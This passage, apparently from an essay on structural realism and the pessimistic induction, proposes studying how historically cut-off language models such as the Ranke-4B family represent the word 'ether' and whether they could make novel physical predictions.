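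The Ranke-4B family may be the most useful set of models for studying the ether. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish, reports that the Ranke models have four billion parameters each and were trained on 80 billion tokens, with text ending at dates between 1913 and 1946. Physicists gave up the ether gradually after Albert Einstein's work of 1905, so the earliest of these models probably learned from many books that treat it as real. Because one team built the whole family, if two of its models place "ether" differently, the difference is more likely to come from the text than from the method.

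Researchers could compare which words lie closest to optical terms in successive models. If Worrall is right about the history, words such as "angle", "reflection" and "polarisation" should keep their positions relative to each other, while the position of "ether" changes. But this result would show only that the models reproduce a continuity in what physicists wrote.

It would be more informative to give an ether-era model some measurements of an effect that nobody had discovered by its date, and ask it to predict others. If it succeeded, it would have made a new prediction in Worrall's sense, although its training text was wrong about what light is. If it failed, we would learn very little. TypewriterLM trained on 54 billion tokens, compared with the trillions that go into a large modern model, so it may simply be bad at physics. (These experiments are inferences, and so is what follows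 about the ether.)

Even as a thought experiment, a language model trained on ether-era text would illustrate the pessimistic induction well. "Ether" would probably have well-defined neighbours in the model's geometry and would help it predict the physics books of the time, just as "electron" helps a modern model. Someone who had only that model and its training text could not tell that physicists would keep Fresnel's equations and drop the ether.
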